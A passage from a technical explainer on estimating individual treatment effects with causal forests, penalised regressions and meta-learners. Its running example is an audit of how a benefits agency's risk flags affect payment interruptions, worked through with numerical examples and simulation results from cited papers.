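$$\hat\tau(x)=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i(x)\,\tilde Y_i\,\tilde T_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i(x)\,\tilde T_i^{\,2}}.$$

The numerator is large when people whose treatment was higher than predicted also had higher outcomes than predicted. The denominator converts this into the effect of going from no flag to a flag. (Other models can use the same residuals.)

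Here is the calculation for a claimant with four equally weighted neighbours, each with a predicted interruption rate of 0.3 and a propensity of 0.5.

| Neighbour | Flagged? | Lost payments? | Treatment residual | Outcome residual | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | +0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 2 | yes | no | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.15 |
| 3 | no | no | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.15 |
| 4 | no | no | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.15 |

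The products add up to 0.5, and the squared treatment residuals add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1. The equal weights cancel, so the estimated effect is 0.5 / 1 = 0.5. This means a flag is estimated to raise this claimant's risk of an interruption by 50 percentage points. If neighbour 1 had kept their payments, their outcome residual would have been −0.3 and the estimate would have been 0.

### How many neighbours an estimate rests on

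Forests usually spread the weight over far more than four people, but counting everyone with a positive weight can overstate how many people the estimate effectively relies on. If one neighbour has a weight of 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each, that one person counts as much as the other fifty combined. A better measure is the *effective neighbourhood size*, $1/\sum_i\alpha_i(x)^2$, which is 4 for the four equal neighbours and about 3.9 for these 51 unequal ones.

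The table shows why this number matters. It assumes equal weights, a propensity of 0.5, flags for half of the neighbours, and interruptions for about one claimant in five.

| Effective neighbourhood size | Change in the estimate if one outcome changes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| 4,000 | 0.0005 | 0.013 |

Larger neighbourhoods reduce noise but include people who are less similar. Suppose the true conditional effect for a claimant with very irregular earnings is 0.30, and the average effect is 0.29 among the 40 most similar claimants and 0.20 among the 4,000 most similar. An estimate from the 40 has almost no bias but a standard error of 0.13, while an estimate from the 4,000 has a standard error of 0.013 but is too low by 0.10 on average.

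The larger neighbourhood is more accurate overall, with a typical error of 0.10 compared with 0.13. But its 95% interval, if centred on 0.20, would run from about 0.175 to 0.225 and miss the true value. The interval from 40 neighbours, if centred on 0.29, would run from 0.04 to 0.54 and contain it. An auditor who tunes a forest for accuracy may therefore get worse intervals. The tuning option in grf aims at accuracy, picking settings such as the minimum leaf size by how well the forest predicts the outcome residuals of people left out of the trees.

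### What the confidence interval promises

To calculate an interval, grf estimates how much $\hat\tau(x)$ would change if the agency's log had contained a different sample of claimants. It grows the trees in small groups, called *little bags*, and every tree in a bag uses the same random half of the data. Trees within a bag differ mainly because of the randomness in growing them, while differences between bags also reflect the choice of data. grf therefore subtracts a suitable fraction of the within-bag variance from the between-bag variance to estimate the sampling variance. The 95% interval is $\hat\tau(x)$ plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of that estimate.

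Claims from the same office may share caseworkers and local habits, which makes them less informative than independent claims. An auditor can set grf to sample whole offices. Athey and Wager sampled whole schools in the same way, using data on 10,391 pupils in 76 schools simulated from a real education trial. Their forest's estimates varied visibly between pupils, but they found no statistically significant differences in the effect once they allowed for the grouping into schools.

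The interval's coverage is *pointwise*, meaning that if an auditor picked one record in advance and repeated the whole analysis on many new samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the conditional effect for that record. This requires large samples, unconfoundedness, overlap and some technical conditions. Even if coverage were exactly 95% for every claimant, an average of about 1,000 intervals out of 20,000 would miss the conditional effect, so the coverage doesn't hold for all claimants at once. It also doesn't apply to a record that the auditor picked because its estimate was the highest.

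The guarantee also does not apply to a claimant's own effect. In simulations from *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects* (2026), a causal forest's intervals contained the individual effect 22% of the time. In the benefits example, individual effects are always whole numbers, so an interval from 0.15 to 0.25 cannot contain any claimant's effect.

Coverage can be well below 95% even for the conditional effect. Wager and Athey reported these results for the original forest, which did not subtract predictions. In each setting, they added characteristics that did not influence the effect.

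| Simulated setting | People | Recorded characteristics | Coverage of 95% intervals | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect, recorded confounding | 500 | 2 to 30 | fell from 95% to 85% | 0.02 throughout |
| Effect depends on two characteristics | 5,000 | 2 to 8 | fell from 97% to 90% | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Effect has a sharp peak | 10,000 | 2 to 8 | fell from 94% to 73% | 0.02 to 0.03 |

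They mainly blamed bias for the drop in coverage to 73%. A forest averages people who have the largest effects with people who have smaller ones, so its intervals for the first group are narrow but centred too low. Matching each person with ten neighbours on each side kept coverage at 90% or more in this setting, but its mean squared error was about ten times as large. In an audit, the forest would understate the harm to the people whom flags harm most.

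Confidence intervals from newer causal forest software can still miss the true effect too often. *Calibrated Inference for the Conditional Average Treatment Effect in the Few-Placebo Regime* (2026) tested a modern causal forest on data with few untreated people, as an auditor might have if an agency flags nearly everyone. The forest's 95% intervals covered the true conditional effect 59% to 83% of the time on simulated data and as little as 34% of the time on a benchmark with real patient characteristics. In *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry*, Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager (2024) caution that individual-level estimates are considerably uncertain and suggest judging them through coarser summaries.

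### When honest estimation helps

Honest estimation is the default in grf, but it leaves only half of each subsample for choosing splits, so a tree is less likely to find the fields that matter. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, measured this drawback on 7,500 benchmark datasets with real characteristics, simulated outcomes and known true effects. They assigned treatment at random to rule out confounding, and excluded 496 datasets in which neither honest nor non-honest forests could detect any variation in effects.

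In the remaining 7,004 datasets, the forest without honesty was more accurate about 75% of the time. The honest forest needed up to 27% more data to match it. Honesty helped only in the tenth of datasets where differences in effects were hardest to detect. There, the honest forest reached the same accuracy with about 7% less data.

The reason is again a tradeoff between bias and variance. Suppose only one field matters. A tree without honesty exaggerates the difference when it splits on that field. An honest tree avoids this exaggeration but misses the field more often, and when it does, it gives everyone roughly the average effect. But honesty also reduces variance, because the noise that made a split look attractive no longer carries over into the estimates. This reduction matters most when true effects vary little between people.

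Hou and Fernández-Loría conclude that forests without honesty are the more sensible default for predicting effects. They accept that honesty may be better for confidence intervals and tests, and suggest fitting a separate forest for each purpose. For most audits, honesty still seems the safer choice. An auditor usually has to show that a difference exists before its exact size matters, and Hou and Fernández-Loría left out the datasets where neither forest could find a difference. Yes-or-no outcomes are also noisy. If one claimant in five loses payments and conditional effects have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the variance of the effects is less than 2% of the variance of the outcome.

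### Bayesian causal forests

Bayesian causal forests take a different approach to noise. They start from the assumption that differences in effects are probably small, and give them up only as far as the data require. Aguilar, Klippert and colleagues (2026), in *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests*, write the model as

$$Y_i=\mu\bigl(X_i,\hat e(X_i)\bigr)+T_i\bigl\{\alpha+g(X_i)\bigr\}+\varepsilon_i .$$

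One set of trees, $\mu$, predicts the outcome without treatment. The constant $\alpha$ is a common effect, and a second set of trees, $g$, describes how the effect differs between records. The term $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Because the two sets of trees are separate, an analyst can let $\mu$ be complicated while shrinking $g$ strongly towards zero. This avoids the false differences in effect that come from fitting two outcome models and penalising them unequally.

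The estimated propensity appears in $\mu$ for a similar reason. If the system flags high-risk claims and shrinkage makes the outcome model's predictions vary too little with risk, the flag's estimated effect will include some of the risk that was already there. Adding the propensity helps $\mu$ account for that risk.

Suppose, in a simplified example with one leaf, that the flagged claimants in the leaf appear to have an effect 0.25 above the common one. The analyst's prior gives such deviations a standard deviation of 0.05, and individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.4. With 10 flagged claimants in the leaf, the model shrinks the deviation to about 0.03. With 1,000, it shrinks the deviation only to about 0.23. The model would shrink a real difference confined to ten people just as much as one due to chance.

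Aguilar and colleagues point out that the usual prior gives every leaf the same variance, so each split lets a tree express more total variation. Their alternative gives each tree a fixed total variance, however many leaves it has, and divides it among the branches. In simulations, this reduced spurious differences and improved accuracy when real differences were confined to a few regions.

Intervals from Bayesian methods can also be too narrow. *Graph-Split Bayesian Causal Forest for Spatial Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation* (2026) compared several Bayesian tree methods on simulated spatial data. The 95% intervals from the paper's own method contained the true conditional effect 96% to 97% of the time. All the competing methods, including the standard Bayesian causal forest, fell short, and the intervals from three of them contained the true effect only 53% to 76% of the time.

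### Forests that compress real differences

An agency might introduce its tool in different offices at different times and record interruptions every month. Researchers have adapted causal forests to such panel data by subtracting each office's average and each month's average, a method known as *fixed effects*. Some versions estimate an effect in each tree and average the results, as the original causal forest did, instead of using similarity weights.

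Aytug (2026), in *Attenuated Heterogeneity in Fixed-Effects Causal Forests, and a Cross-Fitted Correction*, found that this averaging compresses real differences. A tree may put an office with a large effect in a leaf with less affected ones, and averaging over many trees pulls its estimate towards the middle. In simulations, the estimates followed the pattern

$$\hat\tau(x)\approx a+b\,\tau(x),$$

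with $b$ between 0.31 and 0.75, depending on the amount of data, the noise and the number of characteristics. At 0.31, two offices whose true effects differ by 20 percentage points would appear to differ by about 6 on average. A forest with similarity weights did better in every setting, but its slope was still only 0.46 to 0.84. Averaging may not explain the whole gap, because the two forests also subtracted the fixed effects in different ways.

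Adding a constant to every estimate can correct the average effect, but it leaves the differences between estimates too small. Aytug instead uses the data to estimate how much to stretch the predictions, which reduced the mean squared error by 25% to 42% in simulations. The predictions used to estimate the stretch have to be out-of-bag. Otherwise the correction fits the forest's noise and can create differences between offices even when the tool has the same effect in all of them.

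## How penalised regressions and uplift models create or erase differences between people

A causal forest limits noise by averaging over people with similar records. A penalised regression limits it by adding a cost for large coefficients. Suppose an analyst predicts an outcome Y from a standardised score x, which has mean 0 and variance 1, using a line with slope b. (Centring Y removes the need for an intercept.) Ordinary regression picks the b that minimises the sum of squared errors. Ridge regression and the lasso instead minimise

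$$\text{ridge: }\sum_i (Y_i-bx_i)^2+\lambda b^2,\qquad \text{lasso: }\sum_i (Y_i-bx_i)^2+\lambda |b|.$$

Analysts usually choose the penalty λ by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts outcomes left out of the fit. If ordinary regression on n people gives the slope $\hat b$, the two penalised slopes are

$$b_{\text{ridge}}=\frac{n}{n+\lambda}\,\hat b,\qquad b_{\text{lasso}}=\operatorname{sign}(\hat b)\,\max\!\Bigl(|\hat b|-\frac{\lambda}{2n},\,0\Bigr).$$

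Ridge multiplies the slope by a fraction, so the slope never reaches exactly zero. The lasso shrinks the slope by a fixed amount and sets any slope smaller than that amount to zero. The *elastic net* combines both penalties. Shrinking the slope often improves prediction, because the line becomes less noisy even though it is slightly too flat. But an estimated effect is the difference between two predictions, and two slightly flattened lines can differ where the true ones do not.

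### A false effect from data without noise

The simplest way to turn a prediction method into an effect estimate is the *T-learner*, where T stands for two. It fits one outcome model to the flagged claimants and another to the unflagged ones, then subtracts the predictions:

$$\hat\tau_T(x)=\hat\mu_1(x)-\hat\mu_0(x).$$

Let x be a standardised score for how complete a claimant's paperwork is, and let Y be the benefits paid over the next six months, in hundreds of pounds above or below the average. Suppose Y equals x for everyone, flagged or not, so the flag has no effect and the data contain no noise. Suppose also that x has the same mean and variance in the flagged and unflagged groups, so there is no confounding.

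The agency flagged 100 claimants and left 900 unflagged. An analyst fits a separate ridge regression to each group, with a penalty of 100. The slope shrinks from 1 to 100/200 = 0.5 for flagged claimants and from 1 to 900/1,000 = 0.9 for unflagged claimants. The estimated effect of the flag, in hundreds of pounds, is therefore 0.5x − 0.9x = −0.4x. A claimant at x = 2 appears to lose £80 because of the flag, and a claimant at x = −2 appears to gain £80. The estimates correctly average zero, so checking them against the average effect would not reveal that the penalty created these differences.

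Cross-validation would choose a penalty close to zero for data this clean, but real outcomes are noisy, and careful tuning does not remove the false effect. If Y also had random noise with a standard deviation of 10, or £1,000, a penalty of 100 would minimise the expected squared error of the slope in each group, whatever the group's size. Even with both models tuned perfectly for prediction, the estimated effect would still average −0.4x. A penalty of 900 for the unflagged group would make the two slopes match but nearly triple the expected squared error of that group's slope.

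Knaus, Lechner and Strittmatter (2018), in *Machine Learning Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, explain that tuning the two models separately fails because it cannot account for the fact that their errors do less harm when they go in the same direction. Nie and Wager (2017), in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, note that two separate lassos can push the estimated effect away from zero even when the true effect is zero for everyone, and that the problem is worst when the groups differ in size. Weakening the penalty in the smaller group does not solve the problem, because its model then fits noise.

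### Four other ways to build an effect estimate

The T-learner is one of several meta-learners in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (2017). Meta-learners differ mainly in which quantities they model, which determines what a penalty shrinks.

The *S-learner* fits a single outcome model with the flag as one more input. It then predicts each claimant's outcome with the flag switched on and off:

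$$\hat\tau_S(x)=\hat\mu(x,1)-\hat\mu(x,0).$$

An S-learner fits a single model with treatment as one of the inputs, so the penalty can shrink the estimated treatment effect itself, and a tree-based model may never split on treatment. According to *Estimating Individual Treatment Effects using Non-Parametric Regression Models* (2020), S-learners tend to do well when the effect has a simple form, but they apply the same penalty to the treated and untreated groups even when one group's outcomes follow a more complicated pattern.

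The *X-learner* starts with the T-learner's two models and uses each to fill in the outcome that the other group is missing. For a flagged claimant it computes $Y_i-\hat\mu_0(X_i)$, and for an unflagged one $\hat\mu_1(X_i)-Y_i$. It then regresses these differences on the record within each group, which gives two effect models, and combines them:

$$\hat\tau_X(x)=w\,\hat\tau_1(x)+(1-w)\,\hat\tau_0(x),\qquad w=1-\hat e(x).$$

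If few people have flags, most of the weight goes to $\hat\tau_1$, which relies on the outcome model from the larger, unflagged group.

The *R-learner* uses the same residuals as the causal forest, $\tilde Y_i$ and $\tilde T_i$. It looks for the effect function that minimises

$$\sum_i\bigl\{\tilde Y_i-\tilde T_i\,\tau(X_i)\bigr\}^2+\text{penalty on }\tau .$$

The sum is called the *R-loss*. The analyst can penalise differences in the effect heavily while leaving the outcome model flexible.

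The *DR-learner*, short for doubly robust, gives each claimant a rough effect estimate, or pseudo-outcome:

$$\hat\psi_i=\hat\mu_1(X_i)-\hat\mu_0(X_i)+\frac{T_i\{Y_i-\hat\mu_1(X_i)\}}{\hat e(X_i)}-\frac{(1-T_i)\{Y_i-\hat\mu_0(X_i)\}}{1-\hat e(X_i)}.$$

The first two terms are the T-learner's estimate, and the other two correct it using the models' errors on real outcomes. A final regression of $\hat\psi_i$ on the record gives the conditional effect, and this regression can include a second penalty.

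The table shows all five learners applied to the paperwork example. Every regression uses a ridge penalty of 100, and the S-learner's model includes an interaction between the flag and x. The analyst knows that the propensity is 0.1.

| Learner | Where the penalty acts | Estimated effect (truth: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| T | On each group's outcome model | −0.4x |
| S | On the joint outcome model, including the flag's interaction with x | 0.05x |
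| X | On each group's outcome model, then on each effect model | 0 |
| R | On the outcome model, then on the effect model | 0 |
| DR | On each group's outcome model, then on the effect model | 0 |

The DR-learner's estimate of zero is an average of very different pseudo-outcomes. At x = 2, the pseudo-outcome is £920 for a flagged claimant and about −£102 for an unflagged one. These cancel in the average because one claimant in ten has a flag.

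### Uplift models are the same estimators

Marketers use uplift models to find the customers an advertisement would persuade. *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modelling and uplift modelling* (Zhang, Li and Liu, 2020) puts these models and the estimators from causal inference into one framework. The "two-model" approach in uplift modelling is the same as the T-learner in causal inference. Early versions of the S-learner also appeared in the uplift literature, according to *Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects* (2022). Statisticians in the drug industry call both methods "Virtual Twins" (Sechidis, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Using Individualized Treatment Effects to Assess Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*).

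Another common form of uplift model replaces the outcome with a *transformed outcome*,

$$Y_i^*=Y_i\,\frac{T_i-e(X_i)}{e(X_i)\{1-e(X_i)\}},$$

and then predicts $Y^*$ from the record with any regression method. It works because the average of $Y^*$ among people with the same record is their conditional effect. Suppose an agency flags 100 of 1,000 similar claimants, 30 of the flagged and 180 of the unflagged lose their payments, and the propensity is 0.1. Each flagged claimant who lost payments gets a value of 10, each unflagged one who did gets about −1.11, and everyone else gets 0. The average is (300 − 200)/1,000 = 0.10, which matches the difference between the two interruption rates, 30% and 20%.

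This method applies the penalty directly to the effect, but the values going into the regression are extreme. Klippert, Friedrich and Pauly (2026), in *A Guide to Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effects in Competing Risks Settings*, point out that with a yes-or-no outcome each value is either 0 or beyond ±1, although a true effect must lie between −1 and 1. Estimates can therefore fall outside that range. In their simulations this method consistently did worse than the R-learner. The DR-learner divides by the same probabilities, but it divides prediction errors, which are usually smaller than whole outcomes.

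The two traditions also differ in how explicitly they state their assumptions. Uplift methods are typically designed for randomised experiments and often omit explicit assumptions, according to *Augmenting Limited and Biased RCTs through Pseudo-Sample Matching-Based Observational Data Fusion Method* (2025). This is acceptable for a company that randomises its advertisements, but an auditor who runs the same software on a log of flags is implicitly assuming unconfoundedness.

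### Real differences that a lasso removes

An auditor can avoid the T-learner's false effect by fitting both groups at once and penalising the interactions between the treatment and people's characteristics. Nie and Wager describe a lasso that does this, with one penalty for the characteristics and another for the interactions. It shrinks the estimates towards the same effect for everyone, so it can miss real differences between people.

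Suppose an agency flagged 500 of 1,000 claimants at random, and a flag raises the risk of an interruption by 0.10 + 0.04x. The true effect is 18 percentage points for someone at x = 2 and 2 points for someone at x = −2. The analyst fits

$$Y=a+\beta x+(T-\tfrac12)(c+\delta x)+\text{error}$$

with a lasso penalty of 25 on δ and none on the average effect c. The lasso then subtracts 2 × 25/1,000 = 0.05 from the size of δ. The true value, 0.04, is below that threshold, so even data without noise would give everyone an estimated effect of 10 points. If δ were 0.06, the lasso would keep it but report 0.01.

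A penalty of 25 is defensible. If outcomes have a standard deviation of about 0.4, the standard error of δ is about 0.025, so the threshold is about two standard errors. A much weaker penalty would keep many differences that are only noise.

When analysts standardise each characteristic before fitting a lasso, as they usually do, the same threshold erases larger differences in effect when one of the groups is small. A threshold that erases a difference of up to 10 points between two groups of equal size erases one of up to 23 points if one group contains only 5% of claimants. Suppose a flag raises the risk by 30 points for that 5% and by 10 points for everyone else. The lasso would erase this 20-point difference, and the analyst would report the average effect, 11 points, for both groups.

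### Confounding that a penalty leaves behind

In the paperwork example, flagged and unflagged claimants had the same scores on average. Real systems flag people because of their records, and a penalty can then bias the estimates even when the analyst has data on every confounder. Hahn, Murray and Carvalho (2017), in *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference*, call this *regularisation-induced confounding*.

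In an example with 200 flagged and 200 unflagged claimants, benefits again equal x and the flag does nothing. This time the system targets incomplete paperwork, so the average x is 1 lower among flagged claimants. The variance of x within each group is 1. The analyst fits one ridge regression with a penalty of 100 on the slope of x and no penalty on the flag. The penalty shrinks the slope from 1 to 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8. Differences in x therefore account for only 0.8 of the gap in average benefits between the groups. The model attributes the other 0.2 to the flag, which appears to reduce each flagged claimant's benefits by £20.

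If another office flagged people without regard to their paperwork, the same regression would correctly estimate no effect there. An auditor comparing the offices would see a difference caused by the targeting and the penalty together. The cause is in the data, unlike the missing document in office B, so a regression without a penalty would remove the difference.

Hahn and colleagues argue that the bias is largest under *targeted selection*, where decision-makers choose people for treatment by predicting how they would do without it. They suspect this is common in medicine, where doctors tend to treat the patients they expect to do badly. Any system that flags claims by predicted risk selects in much the same way.

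They simulated 200 datasets of 250 patients each. The treatment had the same effect, −1, on everyone, and who received it depended on two recorded blood-pressure readings. The standard version of BART, the tree-based method in Imai's comparison, had a bias of 0.27, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 65% of the time. Patients were at high risk when one reading exceeded the other. Trees need many splits to approximate that diagonal boundary, and BART's prior gives complicated trees low probability. A single split on the treatment could replace many of those splits, because most high-risk patients had received it.

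Adding the estimated propensity as an input, as Bayesian causal forests do, reduced the bias to 0.14 and raised coverage to 95%. In a linear model, the same step can remove the bias entirely if the analyst leaves the propensity's coefficient unpenalised.

Fitting separate models to treated and untreated people did much worse than a Bayesian causal forest in another of their simulations, which had 250 people, a complicated outcome and a true effect of 3 for everyone. The typical error in the conditional effects was 2.42 with two separate BART models and 0.63 with the causal forest.

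### What the R- and DR-learners can correct

The R- and DR-learners protect against errors in the first-stage models of the outcome and the propensity. *Flexibly Estimating and Interpreting Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Laparoscopic Surgery* (2023) explains that, for the DR-learner, the resulting bias involves only a product of the errors in the two. In the paperwork example, the outcome models were badly wrong but the propensity was right, so the product was zero. If the analyst had put the propensity at 0.2 instead of 0.1, the DR-learner's final regression, before any penalty, would have given −0.26x. With correct outcome models, it would have given zero whatever propensity the analyst used. *Towards optimal doubly robust estimation of heterogeneous causal effects* (2020) notes that earlier meta-learners such as the T- and X-learners lack this double protection, so more of the error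 in their outcome models would generally carry into their effect estimates.

Nie and Wager proved a related result for the R-learner, which they call a *quasi-oracle* property. When the last step is a penalised kernel regression, a flexible method for fitting smooth curves, the error shrinks as fast as if the analyst had known the true propensities and average outcomes. The proof assumes overlap and first-stage errors that shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. At exactly that rate, halving the errors would take 16 times as much data. This condition is lenient, but the result concerns large samples, so an auditor cannot use it to judge whether 2,000 claims are enough.

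Neither method removes hidden confounding. In office B, where the log doesn't record missing documents, both learners would still estimate 0.34 instead of 0.10, even with a perfect first stage.

Variance also remains, and dividing by small propensities increases it. *A Tutorial Introduction to Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Meta-learners* (Salditt, Eckes and Nestler, 2023) used all five learners to estimate how counselling affected American adolescents' depressive symptoms five years later, on a scale from 0 to 27. Only about one in ten had received counselling. The largest estimated increase for any adolescent was 5.2 points with the X-learner, 11.4 with the DR-learner and 16.0 with the R-learner, even though the researchers had raised every estimated propensity below 0.01 to 0.01. They considered some of the R- and DR-learners' estimates unreasonably large.

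The R-learner gives little weight to people whose treatment was nearly certain, which usually makes it steadier than the DR-learner. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) recommends the R-learner's residual approach when the effect is known to be constant, because the DR-learner's pseudo-outcomes can be very large even if the first-stage models are perfect.

### When simple effect models do better

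A penalty helps most when true effects vary little. Klippert and colleagues tested this in simulations of *competing risks*, where one event rules out another. A patient who dies of heart failure cannot later die of cancer. Similarly, a claimant who leaves benefits for a job can no longer have payments interrupted. They compared 26 combinations of learners and prediction methods in 33 settings, with 5,000 training records, 25 characteristics and 100 runs per setting.

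The error measure divides the typical error by the standard deviation of the true effects. Giving everyone the true average effect therefore scores 1, and any higher score is worse than not individualising. When effects varied least, elastic-net effect models had clearly lower errors than random forests. The gap narrowed as the variation grew, but elastic nets remained the better choice overall. The S-learners that used Cox regression, a standard model for the time until an event, included no interactions with the treatment. They therefore did best when effects varied least and, in the settings where effects followed a linear pattern, worst when effects varied most.

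The elastic nets had low errors partly because they sometimes estimated the same effect for every patient. The table shows how often each method did this, even though the true effects varied between patients in every row. All four methods used a Cox regression with a lasso penalty in the first stage.

| Spread of true effects, relative to spread of untreated risks | Share treated | R-learner, elastic net | R-learner, forest | DR-learner, elastic net | X-learner, elastic net |
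|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 50% | 66% | 62% | 39% | 1% |
| 0.55 | 50% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.97 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 8% | 93% | 45% | 20% | 0% |

The last row matters most for audits, because agencies often flag only a small share of claims. With half of the patients treated, the R-learner with an elastic net always found some variation of this size. With 8% treated, it estimated the same effect for everyone in 93 of 100 runs. An auditor who got that result might conclude that a system affects everyone alike.

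The advantage of elastic nets depended on the amount of data. In another simulation with 865 training records, R-learners with forests beat those with elastic nets. But even the best method had a median error of 1.76, so the true average effect would have been a much better estimate for each person.

The ranking of methods also varies across other comparisons. Nie and Wager added a known effect to real data on phone calls urging people to vote, and trained on 100,000 people. With flexible first-stage models, the R-learner had a mean squared error of 0.00047 when it modelled the effect with a lasso and 0.00123 when it used boosting, which adds up many small trees. The lasso estimates were somewhat biased, but the boosting estimates were noisy. BART, which was flexible throughout, had an error of 0.00405. But Knaus and colleagues found lasso-based estimators less stable than random forests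 across 24 simulated settings built from real data.

### How an auditor could defend a penalty

To choose a penalty is to choose which differences between people to treat as unlikely. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, write this in general form as

$$\sum_{r}L_r(\theta_r)+\lambda\,\mathcal P(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_R),$$

where $L_r$ measures how badly the parameter $\theta_r$ fits the data for person or group r, and $\mathcal P$ grows with whichever differences the analyst considers implausible. A ridge penalty on the effect suits a world in which many characteristics each change it a little. A lasso suits one in which a few characteristics matter and the rest do not. The T-learner's penalties express no view about effects at all, only about outcomes. Hahn and colleagues point out that giving two separate models the same prior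 makes the effect twice as variable, in terms of variance, as either outcome. That is a strange starting point for anyone who expects a treatment to change outcomes only modestly.

An auditor can restate λ as an assumption about how much an effect varies between people. A ridge penalty on an effect slope gives the same estimate as assuming beforehand that the slope comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt\lambda$, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the outcomes. If σ is 0.4, a penalty of 100 means assuming that the effect of a flag typically changes by about 4 percentage points per unit of the score. The agency and the claimants can then argue about whether that is reasonable, ideally before anyone sees the results. Earlier trials of similar systems would be the best evidence.

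Cross-validation can also support the choice if the auditor tunes the effect model on the R-loss rather than on how well it predicts outcomes. However, the candidates' scores may be nearly equal. In the voting example, the lasso's R-loss on held-out data was 0.1781 and boosting's was 0.1783, although boosting's actual error was more than twice as large. Bi and colleagues add that tuning for average performance can hide errors for a small group. An audit of a particular group should therefore leave that group's interaction with the flag unpenalised and accept a wider confidence interval. For the 5% of claimants in the lasso example, this would replace a precise estimate of 11 points with a noisy one centred on 30.

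## How sampling noise and model choice change a person's estimate

Leaving out a penalty exposes an auditor to more noise, and noise alone can make a flag seem to harm some claimants and protect others. Suppose a flag raises the risk of an interruption from 20% to 30% for every claimant. The auditor sorts the log into neighbourhoods of similar records, each with 100 flagged and 100 unflagged claimants, and subtracts one interruption rate from the other in each neighbourhood. The standard error of each estimate is

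$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{100}+\frac{0.2\times0.8}{100}}\approx0.061.$$

Although the true effect is 0.10 everywhere, about 95% of the estimates would fall between −0.02 and 0.22. With 200 neighbourhoods, about ten would have a negative estimate, as if flags protected people there. The 20 highest estimates would average about 0.21, roughly twice the true effect.

More data reduces sampling noise slowly, because halving the standard error takes four times as many people. Reaching a standard error of 0.01 would take 3,700 flagged and 3,700 unflagged claimants in each neighbourhood. ACC's tool had flagged only about 2,100 claims in total when Bradley reported on it.

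The neighbourhoods in a causal forest overlap, which makes noise harder to recognise. Two claimants with similar records share most of their neighbours, and therefore most of their error. Estimates therefore change smoothly from one record to the next, so chance can look like a pattern, such as harm that rises with age. Growing more trees does not remove this error. *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (2026) explains that a person's treatment is the same in every tree, so their outcome pushes the estimate in a consistent direction across trees. The variance that remains no matter how many trees the analyst grows is the forest's "covariance floor".

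### Why the largest estimates exaggerate

If the errors are unrelated to the true effects, as in the neighbourhood example, the spread of the estimates has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\tau)=\operatorname{Var}(\tau)+\operatorname{Var}(\text{error}).$$

An estimate can be among the highest because the true effect is large, because the error is large and positive, or both. Choosing the claimants with the highest estimates therefore also selects for positive errors, so their estimates are too high on average even if the errors cancel out over all claimants.

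Here is how much this matters when the average effect is 0.10 and the standard error is 0.061, assuming normally distributed effects and errors.

| Standard deviation of true effects | Share of the variance that is real | Average estimate in the top tenth | Average true effect in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 0.03 | 20% | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 0.06 | 49% | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.25 |

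The highest estimates are almost the same in the first two rows, so finding a group of claimants with estimates above 0.20 is poor evidence that effects vary at all.

An auditor can correct for the exaggeration by shrinking each estimate towards the average in proportion to the share that is real. In the second row, an estimate of 0.22 would become about 0.12. Bayesian causal forests do something similar automatically. But the auditor has to estimate that share too. With 200 neighbourhoods and an observed standard deviation of 0.068, subtracting the error variance gives a real variance of 0.0009, with a margin of error of about ±0.0009, so the standard deviation of the true effects could be anywhere from zero to about 0.04. Auditors can use formal tests for heterogeneity to check whether that standard deviation is zero.

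Exaggeration also occurs in real data when effects vary. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) analysed a field experiment that encouraged students to renew their financial aid. It compared estimated effects with actual outcomes in students not used to fit the model. A slope of 1 between estimated and actual effects would mean that a 10-point difference between two estimates corresponds, on average, to a 10-point difference in effect. The slopes were significantly above zero but substantially below one, so the estimated differences were real but exaggerated.

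Differences in treatment effect that appear in the data used to fit a model sometimes disappear in new data, where the sampling errors are different. *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects* used a T-learner to predict which stroke patients aspirin would help or harm. In the data used to fit the model, patients predicted to be harmed did worse on aspirin, and patients predicted to benefit did better. That pattern did not hold in test data from the same trial.

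### Equally accurate models that disagree about a person

Two models can each be right about 80 of the same 100 claimants and still disagree about 40 of them, if they get different people wrong. Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*, and they call the set of models with nearly the best accuracy the *Rashomon set*, after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashōmon*.

Two models can give a person different probabilities and still lead to the same decision. The decision changes only if the probabilities fall on different sides of the cutoff. *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models* found that many models gave patients very different predicted risks, yet generally put more than 70% of patients in the same class as a reference model.

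Most of this research is about predictions. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reviewed the literature and found that only about 24% of papers covered anything beyond conflicting predictions and conflicting explanations of them. The problem is worse for effect estimates because nobody observes the true effect, so it is harder to tell which estimators are equally good. An auditor can check a predicted interruption against what happened to the claimant, but can check an estimated effect only indirectly, with measures such as the R-loss. In Nie and Wager's voting example, the R-loss barely separated a good estimator from a worse one.

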